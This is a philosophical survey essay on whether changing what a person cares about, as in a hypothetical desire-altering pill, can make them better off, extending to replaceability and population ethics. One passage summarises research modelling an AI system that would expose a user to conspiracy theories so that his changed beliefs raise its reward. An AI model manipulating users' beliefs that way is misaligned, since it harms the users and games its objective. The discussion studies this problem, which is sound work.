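Voorhoeve's example of Paul, an artist who could become a banker, illustrates the assumption. Paul's present life as a struggling artist scores 0.8 by his artist's values because he would be indifferent between it and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of the best combination of life and values he can consider (succeeding as an artist who loves art) and a 20 per cent chance of the worst (struggling as an artist with a banker's values). If Paul became a banker, Voorhoeve would construct a new scale in the same way from the best and worst combinations by Paul's new values. Thriving as a banker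 would then score 1.

Each scale represents how Paul ranks lives at one time, and how strongly. But we cannot tell from his choices between gambles whether 1 on the banker's scale is as much welfare as 1 on the artist's. Voorhoeve notes that we are free to choose the zero and the unit of each scale. He does not conclude that the two lives are incomparable, but someone who does can point out that the step from 0.8 to 1 is an improvement only if the two scales are comparable.

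Not every change of taste raises this problem. Voorhoeve imagines a hedonist who plans a birthday dinner at a fish restaurant but comes to prefer steak before the day arrives. She ranks all possible dinners, and all possible tastes, by the pleasure they would give her. That ranking stays the same when her taste changes, so she can compare the two dinners on one scale. Rawls's bare persons have a common scale for the same reason. The woman in the pill case has no such scale, because the pill changes what she thinks is worth wanting as well as what she enjoys.

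Suppose that one unit of satisfaction on her new scale is worth r units on her old one. The pill is better for her if r is above 0.73 and worse if it is below. Someone who thinks the scales are only roughly comparable might accept any rate between 0.5 and 2. On this view, the pill is neither better nor worse for her, because it is better at some acceptable rates and worse at others. But if the new desires had a strength above 220, the pill would be better at every acceptable rate, so rough comparability fails in the same way as a discount.

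Complete incomparability has no such limit. However strong the new desires are, the pill is worse for her if r is low enough, and no fact about the woman rules out so low a value. This view also handles implanted misery correctly, as long as we can tell satisfaction from frustration on each scale. If all the new desires are frustrated, the pill is worse for her at any positive value of r.

The drawback, again, is that comparisons between different people also become doubtful, although St. Jules thinks there is good reason to accept fairly widespread incomparability there. *Subjectivism and Degrees of Well-Being* (Barrett 2021) discusses the connection starting from comparisons between people. Barrett had argued that subjectivists can make sense of these comparisons if they measure welfare by desires instead of preferences. Van der Deijl and Brouwer agreed, but objected that no version of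 the desire theory plausibly explains how well off someone is when she gains or loses desires. If they are right, the desire theory allows comparisons between people but has trouble with the comparison that the pill requires.

Incomparability gives the doctor no reason, for the woman's sake, to withhold the pill, so the view also needs a constraint. The two are more plausible together than either is alone. St. Jules asked why anyone should respect a rule that stops us from doing what is better for a person. If the pill is not better for her, following the rule does not make her worse off, and it makes sense that she should decide between two lives that no common measure can rank. Her friend does not have to call the refusal a sacrifice, and can honestly tell her that neither life is better for her and that it is reasonable to keep the one she loves.

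Together, the two views can explain why nobody may force the pill on the woman, and they are consistent with the claim that it would not be better for her. But they cannot explain why it would be worse for her. On these views, if the gas is drifting towards her window, the nurse may close the window out of respect for her stated wishes. If the wind changes first, though, nobody has any reason to be relieved for her sake, much as Arneson said of the friend who swallowed the pill by accident.

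## When is it right to change what someone cares about?

A principle that explains why the pill makes the woman worse off, and not merely why the doctor wrongs her, must not also condemn ordinary changes in what people care about. People lose old loves and acquire new ones all the time, often because somebody else interfered, and many are better off for it. Chappell made this point to St. Jules, writing that some replacement seems clearly good, such as helping children develop new interests or not blindly marrying the first person one falls in love with. He also mentioned the turnover of generations, which replaces people and not only their desires.

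### Children and first loves

Suppose an eight-year-old girl cares about little except computer games. Her aunt takes her to a choir, and within a year she loves singing and has almost given up the games. Or suppose a nineteen-year-old man wants to marry his first girlfriend right away. His friends persuade him to wait, and he falls out of love and later marries someone else. Without their advice, he might have stayed devoted to his first girlfriend for life. In both cases other people helped to replace an attachment, and hardly anyone would say they did harm.

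St. Jules agrees that such changes can be good, but thinks they are good because of attitudes people already have, or will have anyway. Nearly everyone cares about their own welfare. A hasty marriage puts it at risk, and a bad one gets in the way of most other things a person wants. A child with new interests is less bored and makes friends more easily, and she would want both even if she never sang.

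The woman also cares about her own welfare, and if she cares about it enough, this reply favours the pill too. In the numerical example, the pill frustrates old desires with a total strength of 65. Suppose that x of this 65 is a general wish to enjoy her life, which she can satisfy with or without the pill. With the pill, her old desires then contribute 35 + x − (65 − x), or 2x − 30. That is more than 80 only if x is above 55, which leaves less than 10 of the 65 for her family, her work and everything else. Someone like that is close to Rawls's bare person, and St. Jules has no objection to her taking the pill. The eight-year-old may well be in this position, since she wants fun and company much more than she wants any particular game.

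So the first reply can justify the choir and rule out the pill without counting any new desires. It is less reassuring about a nine-year-old boy whose happiness depends entirely on his grandparents' farm. If his parents move to a city where he will come to love something else, St. Jules has to say that the new love does not make up for the old one. That is not absurd, since parents who move often feel that they are taking something from their children, even when they expect the children to settle.

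St. Jules's other reply is that new interests often reveal dispositions a child already has. Whether she would enjoy certain aspects of singing is a fact about her brain, even if nobody knows it yet. When she tries singing, the pleasure reinforces the activity, and she comes to want what she was already disposed to enjoy. St. Jules's later post, *Some implications of radical empathy*, tentatively extends this to things a person doesn't expect to enjoy. If Alice is disposed to enjoy skiing, perhaps it is better for her to ski more.

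If only the woman's responses as she now is count as dispositions, this reply doesn't support a pill that builds a passion for science from nothing. The reply could support the pill if we also counted it as a disposition that she would love science after taking it. But a steel ball isn't fragile merely because somebody could turn it into glass, and in the same way, the woman isn't disposed to love science merely because a drug could rewire her until she did.

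Acquired tastes make this distinction less clear. Few people enjoy their first coffee or opera, and repeated exposure seems to change people's tastes as well as reveal them. St. Jules can say that something about the early attempts, such as the company, was already pleasant. That is often true, but the agreeable colleagues who gradually draw the woman away from her family may also start by offering something she already enjoys.

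A worse problem is that everyone has far more dispositions than they ever discover. Suppose the woman would always have loved research if she had tried it, and this unused disposition has a strength of 120. Her old desires favour leaving her alone by 110. If satisfying a disposition counts as much as satisfying a desire, the disposition outweighs them, and a manipulator could change her without a pill by finding something she would have loved more than her family and introducing her to it. She could probably also have loved many other men as husbands. To protect her, St. Jules would have to give unused dispositions less weight than attachments, or count them only to the extent that she wants to enjoy herself. On the second option, the reply about dispositions adds little to the reply about welfare.

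### Being glad afterwards

Parents who make a child practise the piano often tell her that she will thank them one day. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, asks when such a prediction is a good argument, starting with choices people make for themselves. One evening Harman was deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film. She realised she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should work. Her reasoning seems excellent, but the same reasoning could lead a fourteen-year-old girl to conclude that she should have a baby. The girl ought to wait, even though if she had the baby she would love the child and would not wish she had waited.

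Harman uses "being glad" to mean preferring what one did to the alternative, which need not involve feeling happy. She also sets aside gladness that is unreasonable or results from misleading evidence. For example, a drug might warp someone's perceptions so that she made terrible choices and was delighted with them. Nobody would take her delight as a reason to use the drug. It is reasonable, by contrast, for the young mother to love her child and be glad that he exists.

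Harman suggests that a principle she calls Reflection for Desires might seem to support this reasoning. The principle says that a person should prefer something now if she reasonably expects that she will reasonably prefer it in future, and that she will be no worse placed then to know the facts or to evaluate them. Some philosophers accept a similar principle about beliefs because they think one should trust one's future self as one would trust an expert. Howard (2015) reports in *Transforming Others* that Harman considers the principle about desires appealing but fallacious, because people can reasonably prefer a trait that has transformed them even if it is worse for them to have it.

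A simpler objection is that the argument leads to a contradiction. The girl can predict that she will be glad whether she has a baby now or waits, so the argument implies both that she should have one now and that she should not. The same problem arises for the woman in the pill case, who will be glad whether or not she takes the pill.

The film is different because Harman would wake up with the same aims she had the night before, and would know better how the evening had served them. After the pill, the woman has stopped loving her family without learning anything new about them. A person's later endorsement is good evidence when she has learned more about something she cared about all along, but poor evidence if the change itself produced it.

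Howard considers the same argument when people use it about others. It is then meant to show that an action is a permissible way to treat a particular person, not that it is right all things considered. One of Howard's examples comes from the journalist A. J. Liebling. An old clown from a famous circus family blamed the shortage of good young clowns on modern scruples. His father had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically, and the clown blessed him for it. Howard thinks the father was obviously not justified, even if he could have predicted this gratitude.

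Howard thinks the father goes wrong by considering only the attitudes his son will have if he breaks the boy's legs. Future attitudes can help to justify a decision, but only if one considers those the person would have in every relevant possible future. For example, a boy who hates his reading lessons will be glad of them later, and if his parents let him off, he will probably come to wish that they had not, so his attitudes in both futures favour the lessons. But if the clown had left his son's legs unbroken, the son would have been very unlikely to grow up wishing them broken, just as the woman would not have grown old wishing for the pill.

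This takes away the doctor's excuse, but it doesn't explain why he should leave the woman alone, because the attitudes she would have in each future still favour that future. Giving priority to the attitudes a person would have if nobody acted would explain it, but a reader of St. Jules's article pointed out a problem. Suppose the woman is about to swallow the pill because she thinks it is a sweet. If nobody acts, she will soon approve of having taken it, so the attitudes she would have without our interference count against warning her. St. Jules's own explanation seems better, which is that the doctor should leave the woman alone because she does not want the pill now and, if left alone, will never regret not taking it.

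The choir example is harder to explain with this test. If the aunt had stayed at home, the girl would probably never have wished that somebody had taken her to hear singing. Under the test, there is no complaint against either choice, so the outing is permitted, but the test doesn't show why it was a kindness.

### Choosing a life one cannot imagine

Harman's writer knows what a morning with a finished paper is like, whereas Howard is concerned with transformative experiences, which people cannot fully imagine in advance. These experiences radically change how people see the world and may alter what they most value. The standard account is L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014), which discusses choosing to have a child and choosing to become a vampire. Paul argues that people cannot make such choices in the usual way, by imagining how each life would be for them and picking the better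 one. She suggests that they can instead choose according to whether they want to discover what the new life and its new preferences will be like.

The pill is an extreme case. The woman may believe that her score will rise and still have no idea what it is like to care only about science. On Paul's proposal, she could take the pill because she wishes to discover this, but if she has no such wish, the high score won't give her one. Likewise, she already knows that she will approve of her new life, but she learns very little from this about what she would be approving of. The doctor cannot use the proposal at all, because his curiosity about who she might become is not a reason for her to become that person.

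Paul's argument concerns what a person can know. Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), deals with a difficulty that remains even if she knows everything, which is that her values at different times disagree. He proposes that she should choose by a weighted average of the values held by her past, present and future selves. Voorhoeve's struggling artist can illustrate the idea, provided that we can compare his present score of 0.8 with the banker's 0.3 by the artist's standards and 1 by the banker's own. If the artist's standards have a weight of w and the banker's have the rest, banking scores

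0.3w + (1 − w) = 1 − 0.7w

and this is more than 0.8 only if w is below about 0.29. If the artist's standards have a third of the weight, he should stay as he is, and if they have a quarter, he should go into banking.

Later endorsement therefore counts for something, but whether it justifies the change depends on the weights. Voorhoeve's approach has one advantage over a simple discount on new desires. His scale stops at 1, so a manipulator cannot overcome the weighting by making the new values ever more intense. But the protection is weaker for someone whose present life goes badly. If the artist's life scored only 0.4, banking would be the better choice unless his artist's standards had at least about 86 per cent of the weight. Many people will find that reasonable, since he has less to lose.

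Philosophers dispute why future values should have any weight now. Parfit objected that subjectivism could not explain the authority our future reasons seem to have over present choices. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, thinks Parfit was partly right, because future reasons do sometimes have authority in current deliberation. If they have it only sometimes, perhaps a person should give some weight to the desires that old age will bring but none to those a doctor could implant. But that difference would need an explanation, which a fixed set of weights does not provide.

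### Wanting only what one can get

In a fable, a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the story to explain adaptive preferences, which people form without noticing because their options are limited. Someone who deliberately trains himself to be content with a modest income has not formed an adaptive preference in this sense, because he directs the change himself. Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes poor women in India who had come to accept violence at home, or lower pay than men, as simply how things are.

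A view that protects existing desires also seems to protect those shaped by deprivation. Suppose a village woman whose parents kept her from school now wants only to run her household and obey her husband, and she gets what she wants. A teacher arrives who could lead her to want more. Necessitarians count her present desires and leave out the ambitions she would acquire. Antifrustrationists add that some of those ambitions would go unfulfilled, because the village has no jobs. The reasoning that protected the other woman from the pill therefore implies that the teacher should not try to change what this woman wants.

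St. Jules has a partial answer, because a person's attitudes include more than the wishes she would state. The village woman may be in pain, tired or lonely, and she minds this even if she has learned not to complain. She would also enjoy some things she has never tried. Adaptation is seldom complete, so in most real cases her own attitudes give the teacher plenty of reason to stay. If adaptation is complete, the view implies that the teacher should leave her alone.

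St. Jules's view does at least imply that what happened to her earlier was wrong. As a girl she wanted to go to school, but after years of being refused she stopped wanting to. This was a slow version of the pill, and on this view her present contentment does not make up for it. Oddly, the view also protects the desires that this replacement produced.

Welfare maximisation has no advantage here. If the village woman's welfare score is already high, maximisers have little reason to change what she cares about. If teaching girls obedience costs less than building them schools, maximisers may even have a reason to raise more girls to be like her.

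In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2017), Rosa Terlazzo argues that the same adaptive preference can be good for someone from one point in time and bad for her from another. Once an experience has transformed a person, what she has come to want can be better for her than what she would otherwise have wanted. But her earlier self might have done better to undergo a different transformation. Terlazzo believes this holds on all the most plausible theories of welfare.

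That seems right about the village woman. A friend who helps her run the household as she likes does her good, just as a friend benefits Dietz's hypnotised reader by buying her *The Song of Roland*. It doesn't follow that her parents did her good by keeping her at home, or that she should do the same to her daughters. Terlazzo's distinction is less helpful to the teacher, who proposes a second transformation. The village woman may care as little about the ambitions of an educated woman as the girl once did about a life of obedience.

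### When a policy changes its judges

The teacher can at least ask the people she meets what they want. Arneson imagines a social planner whose policies shape the desires she then has to satisfy. If she aims to maximise satisfaction, she should bring up citizens to want whatever is plentiful. Aiming instead to satisfy the desires people already have gives her little guidance about citizens who have hardly formed any.

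She can't avoid the problem by doing nothing, either. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) survey research on how preferences form and conclude that no system that structures how people interact is neutral. They add that many institutions shape preferences on purpose. Schools try to make children fair and tolerant, and public health campaigns try to make people stop wanting cigarettes. Most of us approve, and would think less of a school that didn't try to shape its pupils' attitudes to fairness.

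Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who made "nudging" popular, proposed that policy-makers should try to make people better off "as judged by themselves". L. A. Paul and Sunstein point out in *"As Judged by Themselves"* (2019) that this standard may give no clear answer when a policy changes the people judging it. Suppose a city is thinking of closing its centre to cars. Most residents say they would hate it. Five years after the closure, the same residents love walking to work and would hate to go back, but if the council had left the roads open, they would still love driving. Whichever policy the council adopts, the residents will later judge it the better one.

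Some of their wishes will be the same under either policy, such as wanting clean air for their children and wanting to get to work on time. A council can use these shared wishes to settle many questions without choosing between lovers of walking and lovers of driving, and it can put the rest to a vote. Arneson's planner has fewer such wishes to rely on, because her policies change much more of what people will want. The wishes people would have under every policy may be for little more than food, health and company.

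Similar questions arise about AI systems that influence their users. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model such systems by letting the score of each action depend on the user's current state of mind, which the action may change. In one example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. The first exposure scores −100 because he does not want it, but later ones score 100 each because by then he believes the theories. A system that adds up these scores will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules about whose evaluations should count, and find that each either encourages unwelcome influence or is too cautious. One rule allows only policies that the user would rate at least as highly as inaction in every state of mind he could reach, and in Bob's case only inaction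 qualifies. This rule would protect the woman from the pill, but it would also stop the teacher if the village woman objected to the lessons. Later work focuses more on how values change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that designers must understand the mechanism behind a change before they can tell whether to respect it, and Kanwal and Tran want people's values to remain coherent and endorsed on reflection as AI systems influence them.

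### Consent, reasons, continuity and existing aims

Good changes tend to have three features that the forced pill lacks. The person agrees to the change, or changes in response to reasons she can assess for herself. Most of her character survives. The change also serves something she already wanted, as when a man who wants to live to see his grandchildren learns to enjoy running. Chappell noted that such a change can be good even on a view that gives no weight to new desires, since the new desire helps to satisfy the old ones.

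Few cases have all of these features, however, and even some of the clearly good ones lack one or two.

| Change | Consent | Reasons she can assess | Continuity | Serves existing aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The forced pill | No | No | Partial | No |
| The same pill, taken gladly by a bare person | Yes | No | Partial | Yes |
| Medicine against a craving, taken willingly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
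| The same medicine, slipped into her drink | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| School for an unwilling child | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| An argument that ends a religious vocation | To the conversation | Yes | Partial | Often not |
| Slow resignation to life without school | No | No | Yes | No |

Medicine against a craving works by chemistry rather than through reasons, but people don't object to it, because the patient had reasons for taking it. A reader gave St. Jules a less obvious example. A bisexual person would on the whole prefer a relationship with someone of the opposite sex, but loves a partner of the same sex and wants to stay. This person might gladly take a pill that removed the competing attraction and so protected the attachment to their partner. St. Jules accepts that many people would give up some of their preferences, and certainly some of their fears, to be happier. It seems to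 be enough that the person has reasons for choosing the change, even if the change itself does not come about through reasons.

That still leaves changes that nobody chooses. People rarely fall in love because of an argument, and small children acquire most of their attitudes before they can assess reasons. If we insisted on reasons, we would have to condemn every upbringing. A more modest requirement is that parents leave a child able to assess later the attitudes they have given her. This rules out what the clown's father did, because his son could never undo it, but allows what the aunt did, because her niece can give up the choir whenever she likes.

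Continuity is a poor guide to whether a change is right when the other features are missing. The village woman lost her wish for school so slowly that she never became a different person, which made the loss harder to notice and resist. A religious conversion can happen in an afternoon and still seem to the convert and her friends like the best thing that ever happened to her.

Honest argument can also conflict with a person's existing aims. Imagine a nun whose brother gives her good reasons to doubt that God exists. She is persuaded, leaves the convent and loses the community she loved. If she always wanted the truth above all, he has served one of her aims. If she didn't, he has left her worse off, judged either by the attitudes she had when he began or by those she would have kept if he had said nothing. Most people would still not compare him with the doctor. He gave her reasons she could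 have rejected, and she agreed to listen, although she could hardly have agreed in advance to be convinced. But some brothers would have kept quiet for her sake, and it isn't obvious that they would have been wrong.

The medicine slipped into a drink raises the opposite difficulty, because it serves the patient's own aims but still wrongs her, like the operation on the sleeping patient. The village woman's case is harder, because the teacher doubts her aims themselves. The teacher can give her reasons to want more and let her try a lesson. If she listens and still prefers the life she has, the teacher must stop, whether the standard is her consent or her existing aims, although she never consented to acquiring those aims and nobody ever gave her a reason for them.

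## Does the argument carry over from desires to persons?

In all these cases, the person whose attachments change survives to live with the new ones. The word "replaceable" comes from an older debate about killing, where one being dies and another receives the benefit.

### Singer on animals and persons

Peter Singer introduced the idea in the first edition of *Practical Ethics* (1979). He applied it to animals that can feel but are not self-conscious, and so have no conception of their own future life. McMahan (2025) explains in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?* that Singer claimed one may painlessly kill such an animal if one creates another whose life will contain at least as much good as the rest of the first animal's life would have. By 1985 Singer had accepted that the same must hold for humans at a similar mental level, including newborn infants, and many people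 vilified him for it.

The usual example is a farmer who gives his pigs pleasant lives, kills them without distress and breeds others. *The Replaceability Argument in the Ethics of Animal Husbandry* distinguishes two ways to defend him. One is that each pig is better off with a short, happy life than with none. The other is to admit that the pig's death harms it more than its existence benefited it, but argue that the next pig's life makes up for the loss. Only the second defence relies on replacement. In *Taking Life* (2011), an essay on the National Humanities Center's website, Singer pointed out that if it is good to create happy life, we may have to eliminate almost all human beings to make room for a much larger number of small, happy animals.

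Singer wanted to exempt persons from replaceability. At the time he was a preference utilitarian, so he thought killing a person was wrong mainly because it frustrated her wish to go on living. An animal with no idea of its future cannot have this wish, so killing it only prevents some pleasure, which an equal amount of pleasure in another animal's life can replace.

The legal philosopher Herbert Hart saw a gap in this argument. Preference utilitarians already allow other people's preferences to outweigh someone's desire to live, so Hart asked why new preferences, created for the purpose, could not outweigh it too. His question concerns killing, but it is almost the same as the one about the pill.

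Singer answered with what he called the debit view of preferences. Creating a desire opens a debt, and satisfying the desire only cancels it, much as in Fehige's antifrustrationism. For example, nobody makes himself thirsty just because there is plenty of water to drink. If this is right, satisfying a new person's desires adds nothing that could compensate for killing an existing person.

### McMahan's critique

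McMahan thinks thirst is a misleading example. Thirst is usually what Bernard Williams called a conditional desire, which matters only if the person is going to stay alive. A categorical desire, such as the desire to finish a book or see a child grow up, gives the person a reason to stay alive. People start life with no desires and develop categorical ones later. If satisfying these only cancelled out the negative value of having them, nobody's life could be better than neutral as far as desires are concerned, and any that stayed unsatisfied would make it worse.

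Singer tried to avoid this conclusion by adding a second kind of value. He held that pleasure, love and knowledge are good whether or not anyone wants them, so it can be permissible to have a child even though some of the child's desires will be frustrated. McMahan replies that this brings back Hart's problem. If these goods can outweigh a future child's frustrations, enough of them in new lives can also outweigh one existing person's wish to live. Singer could deny that they ever outweigh frustrated desires, but then it would be wrong to have children.

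Another defence of the debit view is that people already want a good life, or want to keep forming new desires, and that new desires serve this existing wish. McMahan asks why anyone would want new desires if satisfying them did her no good. This is also a problem for St. Jules's view that a child's new interests serve her existing concern for her own welfare. If the child comes to love singing for its own sake, her welfare seems to include more than the company and relief from boredom that she already wanted.

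McMahan also rejects Singer's appeal to Parfit's non-identity problem. One woman could cure a genetic defect in the fetus she is carrying, and another could avoid a similar defect by conceiving a different child. Parfit thought it would be equally bad for either woman to do nothing, although only the first would make an existing individual worse off. Singer inferred that creating a happier individual can matter as much as benefiting one who already exists. But in Parfit's cases the same number of people exist whatever anyone chooses, whereas replacement creates someone when otherwise no new person would exist. Suppose we can either save a 20-year-old, who will then live to 80, or create a person who will live to 60. Both options provide 60 more years of good life, yet McMahan finds it hard to believe that we have equally strong reasons for them.

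McMahan still thinks Singer was partly right. On his view, the strength of an individual's interest in a future good depends on how good it will be and how closely the individual is connected psychologically to the one who will enjoy it. A newborn infant has almost no such connections, so it has only a weak interest in its future, and the reason to create a better-off individual can sometimes outweigh this interest. A person's interest in living is normally far stronger. But the reason to create a very large number of happy people might still outweigh it, so McMahan adds a constraint against killing people who have done nothing to make themselves liable to be killed. He doesn't regard the constraint as absolute, but he thinks it will never be permissible in practice to replace a person.

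Singer has since become a hedonist. McMahan argues that this makes no difference to whether persons are replaceable, because that depends on whether a utilitarian counts the welfare of people who would not otherwise exist. The pill likewise was a problem for all the main theories of welfare.

### Bob and Sally

St. Jules argues in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* that the problem has the same structure in both debates. What already exists becomes replaceable because we allow something new to make up for its loss. The figures for the pill also fit a case about two people. Bob is well off and wants to go on living. If he dies, Sally will be born and will be happier than he is. Suppose Bob's life scores +80 if he lives and −30 if he dies early with his plans frustrated, while Sally's scores +150.

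| | The pill | Bob and Sally |
|---|---|---|
| What ends | The woman's attachments | Bob's life |
| Score of the old attachments or of Bob's life | Falls from +80 to −30 | Falls from +80 to −30 |
| What begins | New desires, worth 150 | Sally's life, worth 150 |
| Total after the change | +120 | +120 |
| Who receives the 150 | The woman | Sally |

A total utilitarian must prefer the outcome with Sally, other things being equal. Weak actualism, which judges each outcome by the people who would exist in it, permits either outcome. If Bob lives, only he counts, and his +80 is better than the −30 he would have if Sally replaced him. If Sally takes his place, they both count, and their total of +120 is better than the total of +80 if he had lived. As St. Jules concedes, not every preference-affecting view protects Bob.

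Weak actualism protects him slightly better than it protects the woman's attachments. If we score a life that Sally never has as 0, weak actualism permits the replacement only if her life would be worth more than 110. The woman's new desires needed a strength of only 55, because a life with her family would have frustrated them.

### Does survival make a difference?

The last row of the table shows where the parallel may fail. The woman loses her attachments but receives something in return, whereas Bob gets nothing from Sally's happiness. People accept this kind of exchange within a life whenever they go to the dentist, but few would accept a toothache so that a stranger could be more comfortable. Rawls objected that utilitarians ignore the distinction between persons. Someone who agrees with him could think the pill benefits the woman and still be horrified by what happens to Bob.

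Chappell, in *Value Receptacles*, tries to make utilitarianism respect the distinction. He imagines Connie, who has enough antivenom for only one of two poisoned people and feels no more torn than if she were choosing between a 20-dollar bill and two tens. Chappell thinks she is making a deep moral mistake, because each person's welfare matters separately. But he treats the pleasure of a massage on his left foot and on his right as interchangeable.

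The woman might ask why her love for her daughter should be more like a foot massage than like a person. If it has value of its own, a new passion cannot simply replace it, even though she is the one who will enjoy the new passion. But this does not settle whether she should take the pill, because a utilitarian who values Bob and Sally separately will be torn between them but still choose the larger total. Chappell also thinks death is bad partly because it thwarts someone's projects. This harm may rule out replacing Bob with somebody slightly happier, but a sufficiently happy replacement could still outweigh it.

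The woman may not survive the pill either. If it erased her memories and character as well as her attachments, the person reading science books in her body might be as distinct from her as Sally is from Bob. St. Jules regards killing and replacing someone as a more extreme form of changing her attitudes, in which nothing of her identity remains. McMahan rejects the debit view, but he too says that new desires make a person's life better only if she keeps a high degree of psychological continuity. He could therefore accept that a love of singing benefits a child while denying that a pill this thorough benefits the woman.

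Kowalczyk (2020), in *Persons, Populations, and Value*, argues that personal identity is unimportant in morality. If so, it can't matter much in itself whether the 150 goes to the woman or to someone else, and the parallel becomes closer. A reader of Chappell's essay on saving and creating lives took this idea further by comparing 100 people who live for 100 years with 100 people who live for 50 and are then replaced by 100 others who also live for 50, all equally happy. He thought the two outcomes were morally identical, and suggested that a single life might itself be a series of moments in which someone stops existing and is created again. Chappell found this extremely revisionary. He replied that we may have special reasons to want existing people's lives to continue, even if replacing them makes no difference to the impersonal value of the world.

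### Replacing everyone

Jamieson wrote in 1984 that many philosophers had rejected total utilitarianism because it seemed to allow someone to kill everybody painlessly and replace them with equally happy people. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, notes that philosophers have hardly mentioned this objection since. He describes two cases. In Suboptimal Earth, somebody can kill all humans or all sentient beings and replace them with new ones, perhaps sentient machines, whose total welfare would be higher. In Suboptimal Paradise, nobody suffers to begin with, and the gain in welfare may be tiny. The second case is closer to the pill, because those who die are already happy.

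Knutsson compares these cases with a more familiar objection to negative utilitarianism, the view that only reducing suffering matters. The objection is that this view seems to require killing everyone without replacing them. He argues that this is no worse than the conclusion total utilitarians face. We often find killing less objectionable when it prevents something bad, as when a vet puts down an injured animal, but creating more happiness doesn't seem a good enough reason to kill anyone.

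Antifrustrationists can forbid replacing Bob with Sally, but they may have to allow elimination, because their debit view is open to the argument that Bob, Sally and all their descendants would be better off not existing. In the numerical example, dying early lowers an existing person's score from −10 to −65, a loss of 55. If every future person would also score −10, preventing six future lives for each existing person would outweigh that loss.

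### One generation after another

Replacement seems much less sinister when it involves no killing, as in the turnover of generations that Chappell welcomed. The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, whom Knutsson quotes, thinks it is good that people die and make room for new generations who see the world with fresh eyes. He would even welcome the replacement of humanity by wiser and happier beings, and imagines a night sky in which every light is "a blissful robot". Knutsson adds that, as far as he knows, Tännsjö has not recommended killing people to bring this about.

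St. Jules is inclined to oppose generational turnover unless the people being replaced prefer it on the whole, or their successors will suffer less or have fewer regrets. This sounds strange because everybody dies anyway and most people are glad that others will come after them. If a drug could keep everyone healthy for centuries, but the planet had no room for more children, some people would refuse it because they wanted grandchildren or dreaded living under the same politicians for 300 years. Preference-affecting views can count these reasons, but not the happiness of the children who would never be born, and it is not obvious how much of our approval of turnover depends on that happiness.

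Policies can also change which people will exist in later generations. In *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem*, Pummer describes a carbon policy that would be slightly worse for each of the 8 billion people alive now but would give trillions of later people much better lives. The policy would affect when people conceive children, so those later people would be different individuals from the ones who would exist without it. A necessitarian who counts only people who will exist either way would therefore count the small loss and ignore the enormous gain. St. Jules hopes to avoid this result by comparing how much each set of people would suffer or regret, and cites Pummer's work as a way to do so without concluding that nobody should have children.

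### The procreation asymmetry and extinction

The comparison between desires and people leads to the procreation asymmetry, a familiar puzzle in population ethics. Campbell and Kaczmarek define it as the view that, other things being equal, it is wrong to create a miserable person but permissible not to create a happy one. St. Jules supports this view with the actualist argument that a miserable person's attitudes count against having created him, but a happy person who never exists has no attitudes to count in favour of creating her.

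Frick defends the asymmetry at length in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (2014). Chappell, in *Rethinking the Asymmetry*, argues that it is not a basic moral principle. In his view, we ordinarily have no duty to create happy people because pregnancy and 18 years of childcare are a great deal to ask. He concludes that couples' freedom to remain childless doesn't show that a happy life would have had no value. His argument assumes that it is good in itself for people with "awesome lives" to come into existence. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Chappell's "Rethinking the Asymmetry"* defends the asymmetry against this argument.

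This disagreement matters a great deal if humanity might die out. St. Jules says that preference-affecting views are also neutral about creating happy people, and expects them to give less priority to preventing extinction. Extinction would still be very bad for many people alive now, who would lose their lives and everything they hope to pass on. It might also be worse, or better, for animals or other beings who come later. But on these views, the happy lives that never begin would not count against extinction for their own sake.

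The main objection is that this leaves out most of what would be lost. Suppose that in an extinction 8 billion existing people would each lose 110, the amount an early death deprives Bob of, and that 8 trillion later lives worth 80 each would be prevented. The later lives contain over 700 times as much welfare as the existing people would lose. Even at a tenth of the usual weight, they would matter over 70 times as much. This is why Chappell, who gives new lives only a reduced weight, still sees an overwhelming reason to prevent extinction. In a discussion of his essay, he said that a world with happy lives was better than a barren rock.

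St. Jules can reply, correctly, that nobody on the rock would mind. But nobody would mind if we had prevented only miserable lives either, and we would still think we had avoided something terrible. The actualist argument explains why we may treat the two cases differently, but it does not make the loss of all future happiness seem any less tragic to someone who already finds it so.

### Accepting one claim without the other

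Someone can agree that the pill is not better for the woman and still think that extinction would destroy an enormous amount of value. Whether these beliefs are consistent depends on why that person doesn't count the new desires. If the reason is that nobody misses a desire she never forms, it applies at least as well to a person who never exists. But the reason may instead be Rosati's view that what is good for the woman must suit the person she already is. A future child has no earlier self whom her life could fail to suit. Her love of science would be part of who she was, and her life could be good for her.

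This combination works best if happiness matters because it is good for somebody, as Chappell believes. On that view, if the pill does the woman no good, her new satisfactions add no value to the world, so the doctor cannot justify giving it to her by the value it adds. A theorist who thinks satisfaction is valuable wherever it occurs would still have a reason to give her the pill, even while admitting that it does her no good.

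But anyone who combines the two beliefs in this way still has to explain separately why nobody may kill Bob, because Sally's life would be good for her. Chappell was asked how much weight creating a life should have compared with saving one. He said that he was most comfortable with about 0.5, but could easily be persuaded of anything from 0.2 to 0.8. Sally's life outweighs Bob's loss at a weight of about 0.73, which is within that range and is also where a discount on new desires stopped blocking the pill. At 0.5, it would take two people like Sally to outweigh Bob's loss. Giving existing people absolute priority would protect Bob, but then nobody would have to accept even a slightly higher tax to save trillions of future lives for the sake of the people who would live them. A constraint against killing, like McMahan's, avoids this problem because it forbids killing Bob but not imposing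 the tax.
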